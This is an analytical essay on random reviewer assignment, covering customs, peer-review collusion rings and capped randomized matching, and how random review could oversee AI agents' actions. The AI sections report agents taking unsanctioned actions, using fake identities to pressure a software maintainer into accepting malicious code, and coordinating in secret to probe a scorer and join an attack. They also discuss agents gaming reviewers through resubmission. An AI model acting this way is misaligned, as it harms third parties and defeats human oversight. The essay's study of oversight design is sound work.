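Every draw GasyNet's software made was fair, so checking the software would not have revealed the problem. The company found the missing declarations by comparing its daily list with the list of goods that had cleared customs, but by then the goods had left the port. Customs could have caught them earlier by refusing to release any shipment without a record of GasyNet's draw. If a declaration was withheld, the broker's containers would then have stayed on the dock, and the broker would have had to ask why.

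Customs eventually ended this kind of manipulation with better IT infrastructure. Even when an outside body runs the draw, someone other than the people who send it the list has to check that the list is complete.

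## Reviewer assignment at computer science conferences

Unlike customs declarations, which GasyNet could send to any inspector on duty, conference papers need reviewers who know the subject. Large computer science conferences therefore match papers to reviewers by expertise, relying partly on what reviewers say they want to read. Some authors and reviewers have exploited this to get matched with each other. Since 2020, researchers have developed methods that cap the probability of assigning any given paper to any given reviewer, so that no reviewer can be sure of getting a particular paper. A cap somewhat reduces how well reviewers' expertise fits the papers, and it works better against one dishonest reviewer than against a large group.

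### Scores, bids and load limits

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received about 2,400 submissions a decade ago and more than 21,000 in its most recent cycle. That is too many to match with reviewers by hand, so software does it. The software first gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, which estimates how well the two fit. The score usually combines how closely the paper's text resembles the reviewer's own publications with the reviewer's bids, which state how much the reviewer would like to review particular papers. The organisers set limits, such as three reviewers for each paper and at most six papers for each reviewer, and the software finds the assignment with the highest total score within those limits.

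Reviewers' bids help because text comparison is crude, but they take little effort to make and nobody can check whether they are sincere. They can also outweigh expertise. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain on the NeurIPS blog that some reviewers at the 2024 conference were assigned papers with which they had no measured similarity because they had bid "Very High" on them.

### Steering a deterministic match

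Investigators in one branch of the ACM, a professional society for computing, found that committee members and authors had "colluded to bid and push for each other's papers". *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes this finding and also describes "torpedo reviewing", in which a reviewer bids for a paper in order to reject it. Two or three hostile reviewers who do this every year could keep a new line of research out of a conference.

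The usual matching method always produces the same assignment from the same scores, so a reviewer who understands it can work out which bids will secure a paper. Jecmen and colleagues simulated this with text scores from ICLR 2018, another machine learning conference, which had 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. One dishonest reviewer bid for a target paper and against all the others, while the rest bid in a pattern like that of real reviewers. The reviewer whose publications were the eighth-best match for the target never got it without bidding, but always got it with dishonest bids. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

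Conferences hide reviewers' names from authors, which makes an assigned reviewer harder to bribe or threaten than a judge whose name is public. But hiding names doesn't help when the reviewer is part of the scheme and can tell the author.

### The capped draw

Jecmen and colleagues replace the single best assignment with a draw among many good ones. Let *S*(*r*, *p*) be the similarity score of reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and let *F*(*r*, *p*) be the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. The organisers choose a cap *Q*(*r*, *p*) for each pair, or one cap for all pairs. The algorithm then finds the probabilities that maximise the expected total score,

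Σ *S*(*r*, *p*) × *F*(*r*, *p*), added up over all pairs,

under these conditions:

- Each *F*(*r*, *p*) lies between 0 and *Q*(*r*, *p*).
- Each reviewer's probabilities add up to no more than *k*, the most papers a reviewer can take.
- Each paper's probabilities add up to exactly *ℓ*, the number of reviewers it needs.

This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. A dishonest reviewer can change the scores but not the caps, so if the cap is 50%, no bid, false claim of expertise or edited publication list can give that reviewer more than a 50% chance of getting the target paper.

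Suppose three papers are divided among three reviewers, one each, and a friend of Reviewer C wrote Paper 1. C can bid honestly, or bid for Paper 1 and against the others, which doubles C's score for Paper 1 and halves C's scores for the other two.

| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| C, bidding honestly | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| C, bidding dishonestly | 8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

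There are only six ways to match them, so a reader can check the results by hand. The next table compares the best assignment without a cap to the best draw under a 50% cap, with the total scores in brackets.

| C's bids | No cap | 50% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A–1, B–2, C–3 (24) | Half the time A–1, B–2, C–3 (24), otherwise A–3, B–1, C–2 (17) |
| Dishonest | A–3, B–2, C–1 (22) | Half the time A–3, B–2, C–1 (22), otherwise A–1, B–3, C–2 (14.5) |

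Dishonest bids raise C's chance of getting Paper 1 from zero to 100% without a cap, but only to 50% with the cap. Pushing the score up to 1,000 would not raise that 50% any further. The cap also lowers the expected score from 24 to 20.5, or by about 15%, even when everyone is honest.

The sampling step turns the probabilities into an assignment. Drawing each pair separately could leave a paper with two reviewers or none, so the algorithm looks for a loop of pairs whose probabilities are still between 0 and 100%. In the honest case, the loop runs from A to Paper 1, B, Paper 2, C, Paper 3 and back to A, and all six pairs have a 50% probability. The algorithm raises the probability of every second pair and lowers the others by the same amount until a pair reaches 0 or 100%. This leaves the totals for each reviewer and each paper unchanged. Depending on which pairs it raises, the assignment is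 either A–1, B–2, C–3 or A–3, B–1, C–2.

In a larger problem, the two directions may allow steps of different sizes. If the algorithm can move 20 percentage points one way or 30 the other, it takes the 20-point step with 60% probability and the 30-point step with 40% probability, so the expected change is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. Each round settles at least one pair, and the algorithm repeats until all pairs are settled. Because the expected change in each round is zero, every pair is matched with exactly the probability originally calculated for it.

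### The price in expertise

On the ICLR 2018 data, a 50% cap on every pair's chance of assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. The calculation took 41 seconds on average on an eight-core computer. The loss was smaller than in the example because a large conference has more reviewers who can replace one another. Lower caps reduce similarity further, and a cap can be too low to satisfy, since a paper that needs three reviewers must have at least six candidates under a 50% cap and at least 30 under a 10% cap.

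The 9.2% loss is in similarity score, which is only a prediction of how good the reviews will be. Review quality might fall by less than that if the second-best expert is nearly as good as the best, or by more if the scores leave out something important. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how much fraud a cap prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were cheating.

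In the simulation, dishonest reviewers from unrelated fields occasionally had a slightly better chance of getting the paper they wanted under the capped draw than under the deterministic method, because the draw opened each paper to more reviewers. Their chances stayed below 50%, and an organiser is more likely to notice a bid from someone in the wrong field.

Randomness also helps keep reviewers anonymous when a conference publishes its matching scores and algorithm for researchers to study. If the algorithm were deterministic, authors could run it and identify their reviewers. If it capped the chance of assigning any given reviewer to a paper at 50%, they could never be more than 50% sure that a particular person reviewed their work.

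### Keeping associates apart

Two dishonest reviewers on the same paper can outvote a single honest one. Organisers may therefore want to limit the chance that two close collaborators are assigned the same paper, whatever each one's own chance of being assigned it.

Jecmen and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard if organisers can set a different limit for every combination of two reviewers and a paper. No known method solves every large NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses three-dimensional matching, a problem already known to be hard. Given three sets of equal size and a list of permitted triples, each with one member from every set, the task is to decide whether some of the triples include every member exactly once. If the first two sets are reviewers and the third is papers, each permitted triple is two reviewers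 and a paper they may both review, so a fast method for assigning reviewers would also solve the matching problem.

An easier version covers many practical cases. The organisers sort the reviewers into separate groups, for instance by university, and forbid any two from one group to review the same paper. For each group and paper, the linear programme then also requires the probabilities of the group's members to add up to no more than 1. The sampling step chooses its loops so that a group total of 0.8, for example, ends as 0 or 1. With random groups of 15 at ICLR 2018, this did not lower the assignment's score below what the 50% cap alone allowed. Even when nearly all the reviewers belonged to three huge groups, the assignment kept 99.1% of that score.

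But separating two colluders doesn't reduce the chance that at least one of them gets the paper. If each has a 50% chance and they can never both get it, one of them always will. If they were assigned independently, at least one would get it 75% of the time, though both would get it 25% of the time. The group rule protects a conference against two bad reviews of one paper, but it may make a single bad review more likely.

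### Spreading the probability further

Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, found that a cap alone can leave assignments less random than they could be without losing expertise. Suppose a subject area has three papers and three equally good reviewers. With one reviewer per paper and a 50% cap, the software may give each paper only two possible reviewers, at 50% each. It could instead give all three reviewers a one-in-three chance of getting each paper, with no loss of expertise, but the linear programme ranks the two solutions equally because they have the same expected score.

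Their method, Perturbed Maximization, gives less weight to each further increase in a pair's probability. One version replaces each probability *x* in the total score with *x* − *βx*², where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5 and every score is 1, a paper with two possible reviewers at 50% each contributes 0.75, while a paper with three at one-third each contributes 0.83, so maximizing the total favors the wider spread. In tests on bids from the AAMAS 2015 conference, the method spread the probabilities more widely than the 2020 algorithm without raising the highest probability of any pair or lowering the total score. On the ICLR 2018 data, where scores varied continuously, the highest probability rose by about two percentage points with the wider spread.

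Several of the annual AAAI conferences on artificial intelligence have used the 2020 method, and OpenReview, a widely used conference management system, includes it. NeurIPS first used a randomised assignment in 2024, when it adopted the 2023 method. That assignment kept 98% of the best possible score and raised the number of possible pairs from 62,916 to 191,266.

But the organisers chose a cautious setting that gave little protection against a determined colluder. The most likely pair still had a 90% chance of being matched, and a paper's most likely reviewer had an 86% chance on average. The 98% score is little evidence of how far a cap strong enough to deter collusion would lower it.

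NeurIPS also drew more than once in 2024. Xu and colleagues report that they tried four settings and drew three assignments from each, and that the programme committee chose one of the 12 after comparing their statistics. This is harmless if the committee looks only at overall quality, but a dishonest member who could see the names might look for one particular match. If that match had a 20% chance in each draw, it would appear in at least one of the 12 about 93% of the time. A conference can avoid this risk by choosing its settings first and drawing only once.

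Newer software makes some of these safeguards practical for the largest conferences. At NeurIPS 2024, computing the assignment for each setting took about four hours on a server with 112 cores. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, report a method that handles more than 20,000 papers and as many reviewers in under 20 minutes. It combines a cap with penalties for putting past co-authors on the same paper and for matching two people who have bid on each other's papers. Penalties are weaker than bans, since the software can still make a penalised pairing if the scores are high enough, but they let organisers discourage many kinds of suspicious pairing without solving the hard problem exactly.

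### Collusion between strangers

Early work on collusion rings assumed that members already knew and trusted one another. Xing and Brian describe public posts in which reviewers look for strangers as "bidding teammates" at a named conference. The two agree to bid on each other's papers and to give a high score to any they are assigned. Conflict-of-interest checks can't catch them because they have never worked together.

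A game-theoretic model published in September 2026 divides a deal between two strangers to trade favorable reviews into four stages. One reviewer posts an offer, the two exchange the identities of their papers, each bids in secret, and each reviews the other's paper if assigned to it. In a single round the deal should collapse. Writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a penalty, and it brings the reviewer no benefit because the partner decides separately what to write about the reviewer's own paper. Each stranger can foresee that the other will review honestly, so neither has a reason to bid, reveal a paper or post an offer, however valuable a publication is.

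Repetition can make the deal work. Authors see the reviews of their papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and an online group can remember who broke a promise. Cooperation can last if

*δ* ≥ (*dπ* + *e*)/*b* + *c*/(*ρb*)

Here *b* is the value of one inflated review to the author, *d* is the chance that the conference detects it, and *π* is the penalty. Writing the review takes effort worth *e*, *c* is what the reviewer loses by using up a bid, and *ρ* is the chance that a bid leads to the assignment. The weight *δ* is how much a colluder values the next round compared with this one, including the chance that the partnership survives until then.

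In a simulated conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, colluders using the most evasive strategy got their chosen paper 67.3% of the time. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 35% cut this to 31.1%, and honest reviewers' assignments kept 96.8% of their best possible similarity. The loss of similarity seems smaller than in Jecmen and colleagues' results, where assignments kept 90.8% under a looser cap, but the simulated reviewers may be easier to substitute for one another than real ones.

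Xing and Brian argue that the cap also stops colluders from policing each other. If a partner doesn't turn up as a reviewer, a colluder can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. Colluders could drop a partner after several misses in a row, and in Xing and Brian's model a limit of three to five misses works without a cap. With the cap, colluders would have to tolerate at least seven misses to avoid dropping too many honest partners, but partners would gain by not bidding if the limit were above five, so no limit works. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish their caps, so that colluders know a miss is weak evidence that a partner didn't bid.

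This argument is clever but fragile, because it depends on how much risk colluders will accept. The figures imply that they accept no more than a 10% risk of dropping a faithful partner through bad luck. Under the cap, a faithful partner has about a 15.5% chance of missing five times in a row, so colluders who accepted a 16% risk would again have a workable rule. The cap also has little effect in the formula, since *ρ* affects only the cost of a bid, which the model sets at 2% of the benefit. Lowering *ρ* from 67.3% to 31.1% raises the necessary *δ* by only about 0.03.

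Colluders can also manipulate the text scores to make themselves look like experts, by pruning their publication lists or adding background passages to a paper that resemble a chosen reviewer's work. In the simulation, a dishonest bid alone succeeded 31.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for no bid, and adding text manipulation raised the rate to 85.9%. The manipulation also makes the match look legitimate to anyone who checks it afterwards. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumption that manipulation adds 0.15 to a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. A cap still limits the result, whether or not the score is genuine.

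In the model, better detection does little until colluding is no longer worthwhile. Suppose an inflated review is worth 100 to the author, the penalty is 500, the effort reduces the payoff by 8, a bid reduces it by 2 and succeeds half the time, and *δ* is 0.85. Collusion can last as long as the chance of detection is below 14.6%, so raising that chance from 2% to 10% wouldn't end it. If the penalty were only 200, the conference would have to detect 36.5% of inflated reviews to end it.

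Xing and Brian tested four kinds of collusion detector, and all were weak. They compared the detectors by F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a detector flags every colluder and nobody else. When at most 5% of honest reviewers could be flagged, the highest score was 0.322. It came from searching for reviewers who had bid on each other's papers, but only 53% of those flagged were colluders, and the search missed 77% of colluders. A test for unusual bids caught just 7% of colluders who used the most evasive strategy, but it flagged no honest reviewers, which might make it more useful to organisers who have to justify a punishment.

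Xing and Brian acknowledge that their model rests on several assumptions. Conferences don't release their bids or assignments, so all the results come from simulation. Xing and Brian matched the numbers of papers, reviewers and acceptances to published figures, but had to assume the size of the penalty, the cost of a bid and how much someone loses when a would-be partner reports them. They also assumed that colluders always choose what serves them best, keep the same partner, work at one conference at a time and face a fixed chance of detection. Real colluders may be clumsier and so easier to catch, but those who work at several conferences would be harder to catch.

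In the simulation, collusion also did more harm to particular authors than to the conference. When 5% of reviewers used the most evasive strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places. The papers that replaced them were almost as good, so the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, and an organiser who checked only that average would have missed the problem.

### Repeated attempts and large rings

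A cap limits the chance that any single arrangement succeeds, however the manipulator changes the scores. But authors can resubmit a rejected paper, and each conference gives them a new draw. With a 31.1% chance each time, a colluding pair that tries three conferences has a 67.3% chance of succeeding at least once, which is as good as a single attempt without a cap. The arithmetic is the same as for refiling a lawsuit.

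Rings pose a similar problem within one conference. Some organisers forbid two people to review each other's papers, but three people can get around this by reviewing in a circle. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the ban barely affected such rings, and it reduced the success rate of ordinary pairs only from 31.2% to 25.7%. A cap applies to any ring, but it limits each member separately, so every extra ally gives the ring another chance to succeed.

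*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how the size of a conference affects the chance that members of a ring review each other's papers. If reviewers are drawn purely at random, a larger pool lowers that chance. With four reviewers per paper and a pool of 10,000, an author with 19 allies has a 0.8% chance of getting one of them. If the allies can bid on the paper and each bid succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is about 87%, and adding reviewers to the pool doesn't lower it. The paper also uses simulations to measure how many of a ring's papers were accepted only because of an ally's inflated score.

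| How a pool of 10,000 reviewers gets its papers | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Each ally's bid succeeds 10% of the time | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| Each ally's bid succeeds 30% of the time | 29.2% | 71.0% |

The 35% cap that Xing and Brian tested would allow a 30% success rate. A cap that looks strict for one pair can therefore leave a ring of 20 almost unrestricted. Li and colleagues calculate that each bid must succeed less than 0.55% of the time to keep such a ring's chance of placing an ally on a paper below 10%. For a ring of five, the limit is 2.6%.

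Caps that low would sacrifice much of the expertise that matching is meant to provide. Under a 0.55% cap, a paper that needs four reviewers would have to draw on at least 728 people, and few papers have that many experts. Organisers can instead make each inflated review count for less. When Li and colleagues ignored the highest and lowest score for each paper, rings in pools of 50 reviewers lost 31% of their advantage. But with bidding, cutting the number of reviewers per paper from four to two raised the success of a ring of five from 30% to 46%.

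## Random assignment of reviewers to the actions of AI systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, files and payment accounts. Suppose an agent asks to do something consequential, such as deleting a company's records or paying a new supplier. Under random review, a reviewer would be drawn at random from a pool, and the action would wait until that reviewer approved it. As in a court, the purpose is to prevent anyone with a stake in the action, including the agent, from choosing who decides.

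Nobody appears to have published a test of this scheme. The evidence from courts, audits and peer review suggests that it would protect reviewers well against outsiders. It would help less against an AI system that learns what reviewers accept, and hardly at all against managers who choose the pool of reviewers.

### The nearest proposals

Earlier proposals in AI research randomly choose which actions to review, not who reviews them. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system in which each decision has only a small chance of human review. One person can then oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes something similar for training. One model audits another's answers and flags those it considers wrong, and a judge examines every flagged answer and a random share of the rest.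 The draw comes after the answer and the flag are final, so neither model can know the result in advance.

Random checks of this kind work best against repeated misconduct. If a reviewer examines a random 5% of an agent's actions, a single harmful action has a 5% chance of being checked, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such actions will be. Random checks are little use against an action that does irreparable damage the first time, which needs approval beforehand.

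Other writers want randomly selected citizens to decide AI policy. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, recommends this for AI governance in general, and the blog essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries to oversee very advanced AI. Neither proposal is about approving individual actions by AI systems.

The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, explains why choosing officials by lot helps prevent capture. Powerful people cannot influence who gets the job, and ordinary citizens who serve briefly have no career that a company could advance or ruin. They also don't share the assumptions of a professional class. But Bagg doubts that randomly selected citizens could write laws, because they would need long training, and whoever trained them could manipulate them. He would give them narrow yes-or-no questions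 with criteria fixed in advance, and have an advocate argue each side.

By that test, a random reviewer is suited to deciding whether an agent may pay a supplier $40,000, but not whether a research plan is safe. Bagg's worry about trainers also applies to the agent, because the reviewer usually learns about a request from the agent's description of it. Someone other than the agent would have to supply the facts, or at least the case against approving the request.

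### Current law and practice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems once the Act's rules for them apply. *AllotNet* (2026) notes that these include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its outputs and override them. Article 14 does not require companies to have a person approve every action, or to choose that person at random.

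Some organisations require human decision-makers only for harmful decisions. *AllotNet* describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

Reviewing everything an agent does is unrealistic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts over a long task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends fixed checkpoints based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers could relax them for agents that prove reliable. Random review would have to take place at checkpoints like these.

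In practice the reviewer has usually been the person using the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The check is an AI classifier that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Under either arrangement, the agent faces the same reviewer every time, just as a plaintiff who files in Amarillo faces the same judge.

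### Outsiders, managers and the AI system

Random review would probably work best against outsiders. A supplier who wants an AI agent's payment approved could bribe one of 20 reviewers, but that reviewer would have only a 5% chance of getting the request. If the scheme hides the reviewer's name and the decision comes within minutes, the supplier has almost no time to approach the assigned reviewer. The supplier could still send the agent a misleading invoice, which would reach whichever reviewer got the request.

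Managers have much more influence, because they hire and pay the reviewers and can dismiss those who refuse too many requests. If every reviewer answers to the same manager, choosing among them at random doesn't reduce that influence. Bagg's argument about careers doesn't apply either, because it concerns citizens who return to their own jobs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval act as the overseer, and that companies drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

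Managers may also control which requests enter the random draw. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which agents send requests for human input to the orchestrator, the software that coordinates them, and the orchestrator decides whether to involve a person. Whoever configures that software could keep a request from the reviewers, as customs staff in Toamasina kept declarations from GasyNet.

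The third party that might capture a reviewer is the AI system itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) gives evidence of this from a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes. It then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

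AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI also can't yet say how far the agent believed the situation was fictional. The incident therefore shows that an agent can put pressure on a reviewer, but it doesn't show how often agents would do so. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Sean Mitchell (2026) reported that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

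This agent's research would have been much less useful if the reviewer had been chosen at random and the choice kept secret. If any of 20 maintainers might have received the code, the agent could not have known whom to pressure. But it could still have written a persuasive case for the change, which would have reached the chosen reviewer.

An agent could also learn what reviewers in general accept. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive seemed to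 be understanding how their test's automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers. The agents were partly wrong about the scorer, because they expected a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

A pool of reviewers is also a kind of scorer. Random assignment makes knowledge about any one reviewer less valuable, but agents that share their experience could learn what most of the pool lets through. They would have the advantage that an insurer with 500 court cases a year has over someone who sues once.

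An agent could learn to win reviewers' approval without deliberately trying to. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it will produce more such summaries. Assigning reviewers at random would not interrupt this process, because it depends on how the average reviewer behaves.

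### The arithmetic of panels

Suppose four reviewers in a pool of 20 are captured and approve a harmful request whenever they receive it, while the other 16 always refuse. A single randomly chosen reviewer then approves the request 20% of the time. A randomly chosen panel of three that decides by majority approves it only if at least two members are captured. Of the 1,140 possible panels, 96 have exactly two captured members and four have three, so the panel approves the request about 8.8% of the time.

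If 12 of the 20 reviewers are captured, a single reviewer approves the request 60% of the time and a panel of three approves it 65.6% of the time, because a majority vote increases the advantage of whichever side has most of the pool.

| Captured reviewers in a pool of 20 | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
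| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 12 | 60% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 19.3% |

A company that doesn't know how many reviewers are captured is therefore safer requiring all three to approve. But this lets any one captured reviewer block a request, perhaps to help a competitor. With four captured reviewers in the pool, 51% of panels would include at least one. For an irreversible action, a wrongful refusal usually does less harm than a wrongful approval, so requiring unanimity seems worthwhile, but for routine work it would cause too many delays.

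### One harmful approval or a plan that needs several

Whether to draw a new reviewer for each request depends on the harm the scheme is meant to prevent. Some harms, such as wiping a database, require only one approval. Others require several, as when an agent must open an account, obtain a credential and move money. The next table compares the two kinds of harm, again with four captured reviewers in a pool of 20.

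| | One random reviewer for the whole project | A new draw for each request |
|---|---|---|
| A plan gets all five approvals it needs | 20% | 0.03% |
| At least one of ten harmful requests gets approval | 20% | 89% |

Drawing a new reviewer for each action leaves a harmful plan that needs five approvals almost no chance of success, because a captured reviewer would have to be drawn five times in a row. But it also gives an agent with ten chances to do harm a new draw for each. Assigning one reviewer to the whole project reduces the second risk but increases the first. No single rule is better for both kinds of harm, so the sensible choice is to draw a new reviewer for each new action but require more approvals where a single action could be disastrous.

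The 0.03% figure is correct only if honest reviewers recognise every step as harmful. They may not if each step looks ordinary by itself. One reviewer might let an agent copy a customer list into a shared folder, and another might let it invite a contractor to the folder the next day. Neither would know that together they had given the contractor the list. A judge who keeps a case for years is less likely to miss such a connection than reviewers who each see one request.

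The scheme would help only if it showed each reviewer what the agent had already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on how to present that history, in which 80 volunteers were assigned to four displays and each decided on 12 requests. Two displays contained exactly the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other linked earlier actions to their combined consequences. A reviewer with only a few minutes may need the display that shows those links.

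### Far more decisions and almost free resubmission

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each makes 100 requests a day. Reviewing all 100,000 requests at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. If only 1% of the requests needed human approval, 32 people could spend 15 minutes on each. Having panels of three review them would take 94 people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without supervision.

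Reviewing only 1% of actions makes the scheme practical, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever selects the 1%. It also leaves fewer reviewers to draw from. If only four of the 32 reviewers are working at 3 a.m., each has a 25% chance of getting the next request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Requiring a minimum number of reviewers on duty would also protect the random draw.

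Agents can also resubmit a refused request far more easily than a plaintiff can refile a lawsuit. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for other paths after a refusal, which is often desirable because the other path may be safer. But if four of the 20 reviewers in a pool were captured and each new attempt went to a newly drawn reviewer, an agent would have a 67% chance of getting a harmful request approved within five attempts, by the same formula as for refiled suits. If refused requests returned to the first reviewer, the chance would stay at 20%.

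Recognising a resubmission is harder than in court, where the parties and claims usually stay the same. An agent that may not delete a folder might ask to move it somewhere else, which could be a sensible compromise or the same harm in another form. The first reviewer is best placed to judge, because they know what they objected to. A limit on refusals helps when nobody notices that a request is a resubmission. Claude Code's automated check hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Even three independent draws would give the harmful request in this example a 49% chance of approval, so a limit works best alongside the rule on resubmissions.

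### Approval by habit

A reviewer who approves everything is as dangerous as a captured one, and there is good evidence that many reviewers approve everything. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented a plan instead of a single command.

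Anthropic then tested reviewers directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

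Anthropic sells the product whose automated check did so well, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People did much better in a smaller study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of an agent during a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they made only 18 decisions, and the requests described the actions in plain language.

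The format of an approval request seems to matter a great deal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Adding reviewers to a panel can make habitual approval worse. If each of three people independently catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, a majority vote catches only 5%, because two of them have to be paying attention. If each catches 60%, about the rate in Yan's study, a majority catches 65%. Letting any one of the three block the request raises the figures to 35% and 94%.

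Random assignment could take the review away from a user who wants the agent to finish the job, and spread the work so that nobody has to make 50 decisions in a row. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and enforced breaks for the same reason, arguing that overseeing agents gradually wears down the attention and skill it requires. But a random reviewer also knows less than the user about what the agent is supposed to do, and may find a $40,000 payment plausible when the user would immediately see that it was wrong.

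### When the reviewers are copies of one model

A company that can't afford enough human reviewers may use AI reviewers, which are fast and don't get tired. But if they are all copies of one model, the pool is in effect a single judge. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests. A majority vote of three reviewers would miss 2.8% if their mistakes were unrelated, but three identical copies would all miss the same 10%. An agent that had learned which requests get through could get them approved no matter which reviewer was assigned.

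Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors often overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. Fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

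Kohli measured how many independent voters a panel is worth with a standard formula:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. For the nine models, *r* was 0.391, so *n*ₑ was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many such models were added, *n*ₑ would never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more often than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. People also share blind spots, but fewer of them, and Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

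More capable models may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were only about as informative as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

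Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the 11 were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six alone. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the weaker members made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%. None of these models was deciding whether to let an agent act, so the exact figures may not carry over to that task.

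Anthropic's experiment offers little support for relying on a person and a model to make different mistakes. The automated check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so letting either one block a command would have raised the total to 943. A person who is paying attention would presumably catch more of the commands the check misses.

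### A design and its costs

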